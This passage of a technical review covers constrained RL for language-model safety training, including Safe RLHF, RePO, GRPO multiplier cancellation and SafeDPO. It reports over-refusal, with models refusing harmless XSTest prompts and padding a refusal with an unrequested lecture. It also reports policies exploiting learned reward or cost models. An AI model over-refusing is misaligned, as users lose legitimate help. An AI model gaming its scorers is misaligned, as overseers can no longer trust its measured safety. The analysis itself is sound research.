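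In the small problem, x still converges to 1 if the part of the multiplier that cancels the objective is exact. But if that part underestimates the slope of the reward by 0.5, with K = 1 and ε = 0.1, x settles at 1.05, where the push makes up for the mistake. The error remains because the push inside the layer is proportional control, with no accumulated term to remove it. Kamal and colleagues also describe a "super-twisting" version that brings back the integral term the original method replaced, which in theory avoids both the chattering and the steady error.

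In a test with two variables and a sinusoidal disturbance, the sliding-mode method reached the constraint after 0.495 seconds of simulated time, while gradient and PI multipliers diverged. In a navigation task, it guided a robot through a narrow passage and met its constraints after 0.41 seconds, though with visible chattering. These tests used exact gradients and simulated continuous time. The method also doesn't yet handle inequality constraints, such as cost limits. For safe reinforcement learning, it is mainly useful for explaining how step size, strength of the push and steady error are linked.

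### When no multiplier gives the right answer

Switching also has the advantage of not requiring strong duality, meaning a duality gap of zero, which most theory for multipliers relies on. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning Without Strong Duality*, show that strong duality generally fails in robust constrained reinforcement learning, where the designer knows only that the environment belongs to some set of possible environments and judges a policy by its worst return and worst cost over that set.

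Paternain and colleagues' proof of a zero duality gap requires that any mixture of two policies can be matched by a single policy. With several possible environments, the matching policy may differ between them. The curve of best return against permitted cost can then dip below the straight line between two of its points, and no Lagrange multiplier leads to a policy in the dip.

For example, suppose the reward is x²/10 for x between 0 and 10, and the limit is x ≤ 5. The best allowed x is 5, with a reward of 2.5. For a fixed λ, however, x²/10 − λ(x − 5) is largest at x = 0 or x = 10. If λ is below 1, the maximum is at x = 10, twice the limit, and if λ is above 1, it is at x = 0, where the reward is zero. The lowest upper bound that any λ gives is 5, twice the best allowed reward.

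Switching works in this example because it needs only the current cost and slopes. Starting from x = 1 with a step size of 0.1, x reaches the limit after 82 steps and then stays within about 0.1 of it. The result depends on the starting point, since at x = 0 the slope of the reward is zero and x never moves.

A positive gap doesn't defeat every multiplier method either. It defeats those that find the best policy for each λ. If x and λ change together, the excess in this example obeys

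y″ + (β − 0.2)y′ + αy = 0,

where α and β are again the integral and proportional gains. A gradient-updated multiplier, with β = 0, produces swings that grow, but any β above 0.2 damps them near the solution.

Ma and colleagues' Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) uses no multiplier. "Rectified" again refers to steering the policy back toward the allowed set. They prove that RRPO converges to an approximately optimal policy within the worst-case limits. If the set of possible environments is small enough, the number of updates it needs matches the best-known lower bound. In a grid world, RRPO stayed safe under model uncertainty, while a method that didn't account for the uncertainty could violate the worst-case limit. That comparison supports planning for the worst case, but it doesn't test whether switching does so better than a well-damped multiplier would.

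## Safe RLHF, a multiplier in language-model training

Researchers developed most of these algorithms on simulated robots, where the simulator counts cost exactly. For a language model, cost is a learned estimate of how harmful people would judge a response. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) say their *Safe RLHF* was the first work to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning. They used PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. Starting from a reproduction of the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, they ran the procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

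### Separate labels and a learned zero

In ordinary RLHF, people choose which of two responses is better overall. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so each labeler must decide alone how to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the two separately. The crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

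The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings alone. The cost model, C, needs more than rankings, because adding 5 to every score would leave all the rankings unchanged but would move every response relative to a limit of zero. Its training therefore minimizes the sum of two terms:

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) for each pair, and −log σ(s·C(y)) for each response y.

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 if crowdworkers labeled the response harmful and −1 if they labeled it safe. The first term orders the responses by harmfulness, and the second sets the boundary between safe and harmful at zero. A harmful response adds 0.13 to the second term if its score is 2, but 2.13 if its score is −2.

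The second term is essential. When researchers trained a cost model on rankings alone, the sign of its score matched the safety label for only 55.4% of test responses. With both terms, accuracy was 95.6% in the first round. It fell to 84.5% and 85.9% in the later rounds, for which researchers had added prompts that provoked harmful answers from the current model. In those rounds, the cost model, whose scores controlled the multiplier, misclassified roughly one test response in seven.

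### The constraint and the multiplier update

Safe RLHF treats each response as one episode, and the cost model scores it once, at the last token. Dai and colleagues wanted to keep the cost of every response at or below zero, but they found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. An average lets very safe responses offset harmful ones, a weakness that Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) was later designed to remove. Treating each response separately also ignores harm that builds up over a conversation. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to continuing interactions and provides convergence guarantees for its own primal-dual algorithms. Safe RLHF has no convergence guarantee, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*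 (2025) points out that it also has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the cost limit.

Safe RLHF updates the policy as PPO-Lagrangian does, but divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ. The KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, enters both the reward and the cost with opposite signs, so its weight after the division doesn't depend on λ. Raising λ therefore reduces the weight on helpfulness but not on the KL penalty. The penalty should also damp oscillation, because it has the curvature that the linear example lacked. The same curvature lets some preference-optimization methods compute the multiplier before training.

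The multiplier itself follows an unusual rule:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where J_C is a moving average of recent cost scores. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive without a clamp. For small steps, the rule is equivalent to

1/λ ← 1/λ − α(J_C − d),

which is integral control of 1/λ instead of λ. Its speed depends strongly on where λ is. With α = 0.01 and a steady excess of 2, λ takes about 25 updates to go from 1 to 2 but only about 15 more to go from 2 to 5. In the small problem, where λ* = 2 and the policy's step is also divided by 1 + λ, this lowers the α at which oscillation begins from 1/12 to 1/48.

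The rule also brings back windup, which the clamp at zero prevents in an ordinary multiplier. While cost stays below the limit, 1/λ keeps growing. If cost were 6 below the limit for 150 updates, λ would fall from 1 to 0.1. If cost then rose to 2 above the limit, λ would take 450 updates to return to 1.

### Three rounds of training

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit, d | 0 | −3 | −3 |
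| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate, α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Each round collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and used the previous round's language model as the KL anchor. The limit of −3 adds a margin, because a response with that score has about a 5% chance of being harmful by the cost model's estimate.

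On a set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues also computed Elo scores, which turn pairwise comparisons into ratings. When humans made the comparisons, Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca in helpfulness and 238 points higher in harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer Beaver-v3's response about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 made the comparisons, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

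The first round shifted responses toward lower cost, the second reduced the remaining harmful ones, and the third mainly raised reward while most responses stayed harmless. A limit should produce this pattern once the model satisfies it, because λ falls and training can concentrate on helpfulness. But the prompts, labels and cost models also changed between rounds, so the fall from 53% to 2% reflects the whole procedure, not the multiplier alone.

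### The multiplier and cost curves

The published curves for the first round, which cover about 300 steps, come closer to isolating the multiplier's effect. The multiplier λ rose from 1 to roughly 6 and later fell close to zero, while average cost fell from about 2 to about −6, far below the limit of 0. This looks like the first part of the slow oscillation that integral control produces, cut off before cost could rise again.

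Another possibility is that once the model had learned to refuse harmful requests, keeping cost low no longer required sacrificing helpfulness. The limit would then have stopped binding, λ* would have been zero, and a cost of −6 would not have been overconservative. A longer run would help distinguish the two explanations, because under the first, cost should eventually climb back toward the limit.

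In robot studies, the multiplier usually has much longer to settle, with about 3,000 updates in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. The starting value matters a great deal in a short run, which may be why Safe RLHF starts λ at 0.5 or 1 rather than the 0.001 used in SafePO's example. The stopping point also matters. Dai and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same run, using a small human evaluation and learned scores, and kept one that seemed well trained but not over-optimized, so the model they evaluated was not necessarily the last iterate.

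### Comparison with fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also trained models on the fixed combination R − νC, where R is the reward model's score, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared these models' responses with Alpaca's. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. The models trained with weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

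In theory, a fixed weight equal to λ* gives the same best policy, so this lead needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that a learned multiplier can be high while the model is unsafe and low afterwards, whereas a fixed weight keeps pushing the cost score down long after the response is safe. Another is that the printed formula for the fixed weight doesn't divide the combined score by 1 + ν. At ν = 10, the reward and cost scores therefore have more than five times as much weight relative to the KL penalty as they do in Safe RLHF at λ = 10. If the experiments followed the formula, models with high fixed weights could drift much further from Alpaca, which would count against them for reasons unrelated to whether the weight was learned.

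### Using limits against over-optimization

Drift matters because a policy can exploit a learned score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgment and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimizing the second model's score too far can lower the gold-standard score. By contrast, a simulator's collision count doesn't become less accurate as the robot moves away from its starting policy, though it may be an incomplete definition of safety.

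Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) turn this problem into a constraint in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards: METEOR, which measures similarity to the human reply, and whether a classifier assigned the model's reply to the same category of intent as the human's, such as a question. Their standard for true quality was an average of six other text metrics, three for wording and three for diversity, with no human ratings.

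To find the limits, they first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. Quality rose and then fell as the reward increased, and they call the turning point a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, they then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both and found that it peaked at a METEOR reward of 0.23 and an intent reward of 0.48. Limits set at those values worked better than limits set at the two separate turning points, and better than limits 10% higher or lower.

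They compared several ways to use the limits:

- μ-PPO stays as close as possible to the starting model while keeping each reward at or above its proxy point.
- ξ-PPO does the same but requires each reward to equal its proxy point.
- All-PPO maximizes the rewards while keeping each one at or below its proxy point.

The first two reached higher quality than ordinary PPO with fixed weights tuned over ten runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later re-implemented the approach with a single learned reward model in place of METEOR and intent.

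### Bounded multipliers that still oscillate

Moskovitz and colleagues bounded the multipliers by passing them through a squashing function. μ-PPO and All-PPO used a sigmoid, which gives weights between 0 and 1. ξ-PPO used the hyperbolic tangent, which gives weights between −1 and 1, so a reward above its target could receive a negative weight and come back down.

The bound prevents one constraint from overwhelming the update, but it also makes weights near their limits change slowly, because the gradient passes through the squashing function, which is nearly flat at its ends. For the same violation, a sigmoid weight of 0.99 changes more than 600 times as slowly as a weight of 0.5. Momentum was found to make the weights "sticky", keeping them high after the constraint was satisfied, so it was reduced to 0.1.

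Their curves for individual runs show the multipliers oscillating, most of all in All-PPO. In ξ-PPO, the METEOR multiplier also oscillated, but with long stable periods. They attribute All-PPO's instability to its "paradoxical" objective, which maximizes the same quantities that the constraints hold down. But every binding cost limit creates this kind of conflict, so curvature may be the better explanation. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO have the KL divergence as their main objective, and its curvature damps the oscillations. All-PPO's main objective is linear in the response probabilities and includes the KL divergence only through a further constraint.

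A standard run had 100 rounds of fresh data. In longer runs of 300 rounds with three seeds, ξ-PPO was more stable than ordinary PPO, but one run became unstable after about 200 rounds. Its METEOR score fell below the limit and its quality dropped. A standard run would have ended before this happened, so stability over 100 rounds is weak evidence that a multiplier has settled.

Ordinary RLHF also often contains a multiplier. In a common recipe, the weight β on the KL penalty rises by a small percentage when the divergence exceeds a target and falls when the divergence is below it. Moskovitz and colleagues note that β behaves like a Lagrange multiplier for a limit on KL divergence. The recipe treats any relative excess above 20% as 20%, so β rises no faster for a large violation than for a 20% one.

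### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

Much recent training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result serves as the advantage, so GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate it, but dividing by the standard deviation causes problems for a Lagrange multiplier.

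Suppose the reward for a response to a harmful prompt is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the response is harmful, and the multiplier subtracts a further λp. Two responses with p = 0.2 and p = 0.6 have rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 at λ = 0, and 0 and −2 at λ = 4. After standardization, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. This happened in training in *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026), where the multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 without changing the policy. 10.2% of responses to held-out harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% when there was no limit. The same problem could affect SAFETY-GRPO, which *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives. Its reward is just the negative of the weighted costs, so with a single constraint and ordinary standardization, λ would cancel out.

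When reward and cost differ, λ doesn't cancel, but standardizing their combination distorts its effect. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that each cost's effective weight becomes its multiplier times that cost's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the whole combination. Raising one multiplier therefore also changes the effective weights on the reward and on every other cost. To fix this, Girgis and colleagues standardize the reward and each cost separately, then combine them with the multipliers. In a grid world with lava tiles and a battery, where each kind of violation had a limit of 1%, this made learning more stable than standardizing the combination. They also report better adherence to limits in a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

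With this remedy, the same λ penalizes a rare violation more heavily than a common one, so the penalty per unit of cost is no longer fixed. If one response in a group of eight violates a constraint, its standardized cost is 2.65, but if four do, each of those four has a standardized cost of 1. Girgis and colleagues partly acknowledge this drawback when they note that the remedy doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation keeps the penalty per unit of cost fixed.

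### When the scorer's average is wrong

Han applied both remedies to Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that reads images and text. Training limited harmful responses to 10% of harmful prompts and refusals to 10% of benign ones, with a separate multiplier for each limit. Another model scored the responses. GRPO only needs the scorer to rank responses to the same prompt correctly, but the multiplier's update compares the scorer's average with the limit, so the average has to be right too. If the average is too high by b, a limit of ε acts like a limit of ε − b.

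The scorer's average refusal probability on benign prompts was 0.18, while a separate judge model measured a refusal rate of 0.02. The limit of 0.10 therefore acted like a limit of −0.06, which no policy can reach. The refusal multiplier kept rising and pushed against refusals that were already rare, which weakened the effect of the harm limit. To fix this, Han fitted a correction on about 200 labeled responses per question and applied it wherever the multiplier was involved. The table gives averages over three seeds. The two runs with limits used separately standardized advantages.

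| Training | Harmful responses | Refusals of benign prompts | Final λ for harm, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% | – |
| Limits, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10, 2.42 |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92, 0.00 |

Correction made the harm limit much more effective. Refusals rose on the 100 benign prompts in the table, though a larger test of 400 benign prompts found a refusal rate of at most 2%.

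Runs lasted only 80 steps, and the multipliers probably hadn't settled with either uncorrected or corrected scores. With uncorrected scores, the apparent excess of 0.08 and the learning rate of 0.5 would raise the refusal multiplier by 0.04 per step, or 3.2 over the run. One run reached 2.8, close to this estimate and far below the cap of 10, which would take 250 steps to reach. With corrected scores, the harm multiplier was probably still falling, although Han describes it as settling. In one such run, the labeled harm rate over the last 20 steps was 3.2%, well below the 10% limit. At that rate, the multiplier should fall by about 0.034 per step, so a value near 2 would take about 60 more steps to reach zero. The low harm rate at the end may therefore be partly due to a multiplier that had overshot.

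Tighter limits still reduced harmful answers, as intended. With calibrated scores, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on held-out prompts. These rates need not match the limits, because the training prompts came from a different mix and included only prompts that the starting model answered harmfully some of the time.

Likewise, if Safe RLHF's cost model underestimated the average cost by 1, a limit of −3 would allow a true average cost of up to −2.

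### Multimodal and robot-control models

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that read images. It reports that the size of λ affected stability much more than in text-only training, and it keeps λ below a fixed maximum. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also caps λ, in a small test of the Safe RLHF objective on the 70-million-parameter model Pythia. A cap restricts how far λ can overshoot, but if the cap is below λ*, training cannot reach the constraint's limit.

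Multipliers have also returned to robotics in the training of vision-language-action models, which take camera images and instructions and output movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which treats the training of such a model as a CMDP with a separate limit for each safety cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses GRPO, standardizes reward and cost separately, and updates the multiplier by gradient steps. It sets the KL weight to zero and relies on clipping to keep each policy update small. Unlike the KL penalty in Safe RLHF, clipping doesn't pull the policy back toward a starting model.

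*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that Lagrangian training of these models often leaves either violations or excessive caution. Its alternative resembles switching but decides separately for each situation. A learned safety critic estimates whether the robot can still avoid danger, and training maximizes reward where it can and teaches recovery near unsafe states. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, ShieldVLA had 57% less cumulative safety cost than SafeVLA on average, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. SafeVLA's higher cumulative cost could come from a slow multiplier, from oscillation, or from using the cost that its limits allow. Distinguishing these explanations would require curves of cost and λ from single runs.

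## Rectified Policy Optimization, a penalty on each unsafe response

Safe RLHF limits only the average cost of a model's responses. Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) instead tries to keep the cost of every response at or below zero. It is called "rectified" because it counts only the positive part of each response's cost. Peng, Guo and colleagues introduced it in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. The figures below come from a February 2025 revision.

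### Safety compensation

Suppose a model answers two prompts and the cost model scores the answers −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies an average limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. A Lagrange multiplier on the average cost doesn't correct it, because lowering the first score from −10 to −15 changes the Lagrangian by the same amount as lowering the second from 5 to 0. Once the average is below the limit, the multiplier λ also falls, which weakens the penalty on the remaining unsafe answers.

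RePO replaces each cost C with C⁺ = max(0, C). The two scores become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Because C⁺ is never negative, its average can be zero only if every response is safe. This turns the limit on each response into a limit on an average, which training can estimate from a batch.

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF and with RePO on three sets of prompts, using five random seeds. Alpaca's initial average cost was above zero on the first set, close to zero on the second and below zero on the third. On the third set, nearly half of its responses were unsafe despite the low average, and Safe RLHF did not make the model safer. Late in training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO.

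### One update of RePO

Each update has four stages:

1. Generate a response to each prompt in a batch, and score it with the reward model and the cost model.
2. Split the batch into safe responses, with a cost of at most zero, and unsafe ones.
3. Take a PPO step that uses the advantage A_R for safe responses and (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ) for unsafe ones.
4. Set λ ← min(λ + α × (the average of C⁺ over the batch), λ_max).

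If four responses have costs of −10, −2, 3 and 5, the average of C⁺ is 2, so at α = 0.1 the weight λ rises by 0.2. The ordinary average is −1, so a multiplier updated using the average cost would fall.

The split also keeps a high λ from affecting the choice between safe responses. Suppose a harmless prompt has two likely responses, a useful answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of −3, and a refusal with a reward of −1 and a cost of −10. Under a limit on average cost with λ = 1, the useful answer scores 2 + 3 = 5 and the refusal scores −1 + 10 = 9, so training favors the refusal. In RePO both costs count as zero, so the useful answer scores higher at any λ.

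In the Alpaca experiment, Peng and colleagues multiplied the reward part of the objective by 0.1 and kept λ between 1 and 15. For an unsafe response, the weights on reward and cost are 0.05 and 0.5 at λ = 1, and 0.006 and 0.94 at λ = 15. Cost always has at least ten times the weight of reward on these responses, so RePO raises reward on safe responses and mainly lowers cost on unsafe ones. CRPO also chooses between raising reward and lowering cost, but it does so once per batch, based on average cost.

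The stated objective penalizes any response with a cost above zero, but the practical update uses A_C, which measures a response's cost relative to the model's average for that prompt. Suppose a model's responses to a prompt have a cost of 10 in 45% of cases, 5 in 45% and −5 in 10%, for an average of 6.25. The cost term then makes the response with a cost of 5 more probable, because 5 is below average, while the safe response gets no credit for its low cost. This should change once the worst responses become rare, because the average then drops below 5 and the cost term makes the milder unsafe response less probable too.

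### A penalty that never falls

λ never falls, because each update adds an average of numbers that are zero or positive. It will usually keep rising until it reaches the cap, because a language model gives every possible response some probability, including unsafe ones, and the cost model sometimes scores a harmless response above zero. Alpaca's average cost on test prompts was 6.24. At that average cost, λ would rise by at least 0.62 per update and go from 1 to 15 within 23 updates. If only 4% of responses were unsafe, with an average cost of 3, λ would still rise by 0.012 per update.

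An ordinary multiplier that rose past λ* in this way would make the policy far too cautious. In the small problem with RePO's rectified cost, however, the quantity to minimize becomes

½(x − 3)² + λ·max(0, x − 1),

and x = 1 is the best choice for every λ of at least λ*, which is 2. The penalty therefore has to be high enough, but it doesn't have to be exact.

Peng and colleagues call λ a non-decreasing penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier, because the usual duality theory requires some policy strictly inside the limit, and no policy can have an average C⁺ below zero.

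For language models, no finite penalty reduces the probability of unsafe responses to exactly zero, but a moderate one can come very close. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, prove this for a fixed penalty on every unsafe response. If the starting model gives safe responses a total probability of at least δ, the best policy gives unsafe responses a probability of at most ε once the penalty reaches

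(the range of rewards) + β·ln((1 − δ)/δ) + β·ln((1 − ε)/ε),

where β is the weight on the KL penalty. With a reward range of 10, β = 0.1, δ = 1% and ε = 0.1%, the penalty must be about 11.2. Reducing ε to 0.01% adds only 0.23. This describes the best possible policy, so any unsafe responses that remain at a high penalty mostly reflect incomplete training or errors in the safety scores.

A penalty coefficient that never falls also prevents the slow oscillation of integral control. In the small problem with α = 1, and without the division by 1 + λ, RePO's first overshoot is the same as that of a gradient-updated multiplier, and λ is 2.33 in both cases when x returns to the limit of 1. The ordinary multiplier then pushes x further below the limit. RePO's penalty disappears once x is at or below 1, so the reward pushes x back up at a speed of 2. Just above 1, the penalty outweighs the reward,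 and x falls at a speed of 0.33. In continuous time, x therefore stays at 1.

With discrete steps, x instead moves back and forth across the limit, and λ rises each time x exceeds it. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the steps from becoming too large. At λ = 15, with a step size of 0.1, one step from x = 1.2 would send x to −0.12 without the division, but only to 1.12 with it. As λ grows, the divided step approaches a decrease of 0.1, which is CRPO's cost step.

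Chattering should be much weaker in a language model, because each response in a batch switches separately. The overall weight on cost therefore rises gradually with the share of unsafe responses, much as it does under soft switching. The published curves can't be used to confirm this because they average five seeds.

### Results from Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages on labeled pairs of responses. They started from Alpaca-7B and from Llama 3.2-3B, which they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used the cost model to score responses to test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the training dataset. They also used GPT-4o to judge responses to about 500 prompts, most of them from other datasets. A response counted as safe if GPT-4o scored it above 5 out of 10.

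| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
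| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF rows show safety compensation. On Llama, Safe RLHF's average cost was almost 7 below zero, but nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe. On Alpaca, RePO's average cost was only 1.35 lower than Safe RLHF's, but 3.9% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 9.4% for Safe RLHF. The difference in average cost alone seems unlikely to explain this.

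The cost model that graded the responses also guided RePO's training, so RePO might have learned to exploit its errors. GPT-4o's ratings make this less likely. On 100 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o rated 94% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's responses safe, close to the cost model's figure for the full test set. It rated 81% of responses safe for Safe RLHF and 69% for SACPO, both roughly ten points below the cost model's figures. If RePO had exploited the cost model, its gap should have been the largest. GPT-4o's overall figures are lower mainly because of harder prompts, such as requests involving dangerous advice about physical safety, where it rated only 49% of RePO's responses safe.

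RePO wasn't the safest method on every kind of prompt. On 40 controversial topics, GPT-4o rated about 80% of SACPO's responses safe, compared with 67.5% of RePO's, though a set this small leaves a wide margin of error.

### Baselines and settings

The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the rectified cost. Peng and colleagues treat it as an ablation because they consider that cost the main difference between the two algorithms, but the Alpaca baselines are checkpoints that other researchers released, not runs with matched settings. The Safe RLHF checkpoint is also only the first-round model, Beaver-v1, so the results don't show that RePO is safer than Beaver-v3.

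Peng and colleagues trained all the Llama-based models themselves, but RePO's policy learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's. They also list a reward scale of 0.05 for RePO and none for Safe RLHF. If Safe RLHF used a scale of 1, its λ would have to be 20 times as large to give cost the same relative weight. SACPO used the settings from its original Alpaca experiments, which may not suit Llama, and its average cost remained above zero.

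Even with matched settings, the comparison would test two changes together. RePO constrains the cost of each response instead of the average cost, and it uses a multiplier that can only rise instead of one that can rise and fall. Separating their effects would require a run that limits the average of C⁺ to a small positive number, such as 0.1, and uses a multiplier that can still fall. That run would remove nearly all safety compensation but could still oscillate. Peng and colleagues don't report such a run, so their results support counting only positive costs but don't show that the multiplier should never fall.

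Han's limit on the estimated probability of harm, from the last section, is an intermediate case. A probability can't go below zero, so a response can be at most 10 percentage points below a limit of 10%. It therefore takes nine perfectly safe responses to offset one that is certainly harmful, whereas one very safe response was more than enough in the example at the start.

### Whether helpfulness survived

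The evidence that RePO preserves helpfulness is weaker than the evidence that it improves safety. The changes in reward were measured with the same reward model that guided training. GPT-4o rated RePO's responses better than the original Alpaca's in 67.64% of cases and worse in 7.95%, but it was instructed to prioritize harmlessness, so this comparison doesn't measure helpfulness separately.

On the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o rated 86% of the RePO-trained Llama's responses safe, compared with 73% for Safe RLHF. When it compared the two models' responses directly, however, it preferred each model's response 42% of the time. GPT-4o gave priority to harmlessness in that comparison, so RePO's responses were probably worse in other ways. One published example shows a possible reason. Asked for a baseball player's home address, the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca declined in one sentence, while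 the RePO version added a long lecture on privacy, advice about the user's own data and a disclaimer.

Human ratings can also differ from automatic ones. Kim and colleagues had five people rate responses to 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The ordinary fine-tuned model scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. Safe RLHF scored 0.932 and 0.497, and SafeDPO, which also imposes a limit on each response but trains on labeled pairs, scored 0.943 and 0.499. Automatic graders had not rated the fine-tuned model the most helpful of the three, and Kim and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may favor safer responses even when asked only about helpfulness. Much of the gap in human helpfulness ratings may reflect Safe RLHF and SafeDPO properly refusing dangerous requests, so measuring excessive caution requires harmless prompts.

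### Constraining the distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness of averages without limiting every response. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the whole distribution of the trained model's costs with that of a reference model. If both sets of costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the trained model is safer in the strict sense when its cost at every rank is no higher than the reference model's.

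The constraint used in training is looser. It averages the reductions in cost over all ranks, counting any increase as zero, and requires the average to reach a set level. A large reduction at one rank can therefore again compensate for an increase at another. If the reference model's costs are −10 and 5 and the trained model's are −20 and 8, the measured improvement is 5, although the unsafe response has become worse. RAD can reduce this problem by giving more weight to the highest costs. If all the weight is on the higher cost in this example, the measured improvement is zero.

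In experiments, RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on prompts unlike those in training, and remained competitive in helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* instead presents a method meant to ensure, with high probability, that the trained model meets the limit. The limit still applies to average cost, so safe responses can offset harmful ones.

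### Refusals of harmless requests

Overconservative language models often over-refuse, meaning they reject harmless requests. Peng and colleagues don't report a test for over-refusal, so the closest evidence on a per-response limit comes from SafeDPO. Kim and colleagues used XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which resemble dangerous prompts. One harmless prompt is a question about how to kill someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 graded the responses, and both partial and full refusals counted as over-refusal. The first row below is for a model trained only on helpfulness preferences, and the second is for one trained only on harmlessness preferences.

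| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| Harmlessness only | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave 31 fewer unsafe responses than Safe RLHF but refused 23 more harmless prompts. All of these models probably refuse harmless requests less often in ordinary use, because few ordinary requests look as much like dangerous ones as these test prompts do.

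Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's extra refusals to its strict constraint. An average limit allows a small probability of unsafe responses, so the model can answer borderline requests. In theory, though, a per-response limit shouldn't cause refusals of harmless requests, because if every likely response to a prompt is safe, the limit doesn't change the best policy for that prompt. An average limit can reward a needless refusal, as in the earlier example where a refusal had a cost of −10. The extra refusals are therefore more likely to come from how the network generalizes, or from errors in the safety labels, than from the constraint itself. SafeDPO also differs from Safe RLHF in its training data and loss, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

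*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such generalization can happen. Harmful training prompts also contain harmless wording, which the model learns to associate with refusal. It then refuses harmless requests that share the wording. This could happen in RePO too. A high λ has no direct effect on safe responses, but all responses depend on the same network parameters, so strongly penalizing unsafe responses to one prompt can change the responses to similar, harmless prompts.

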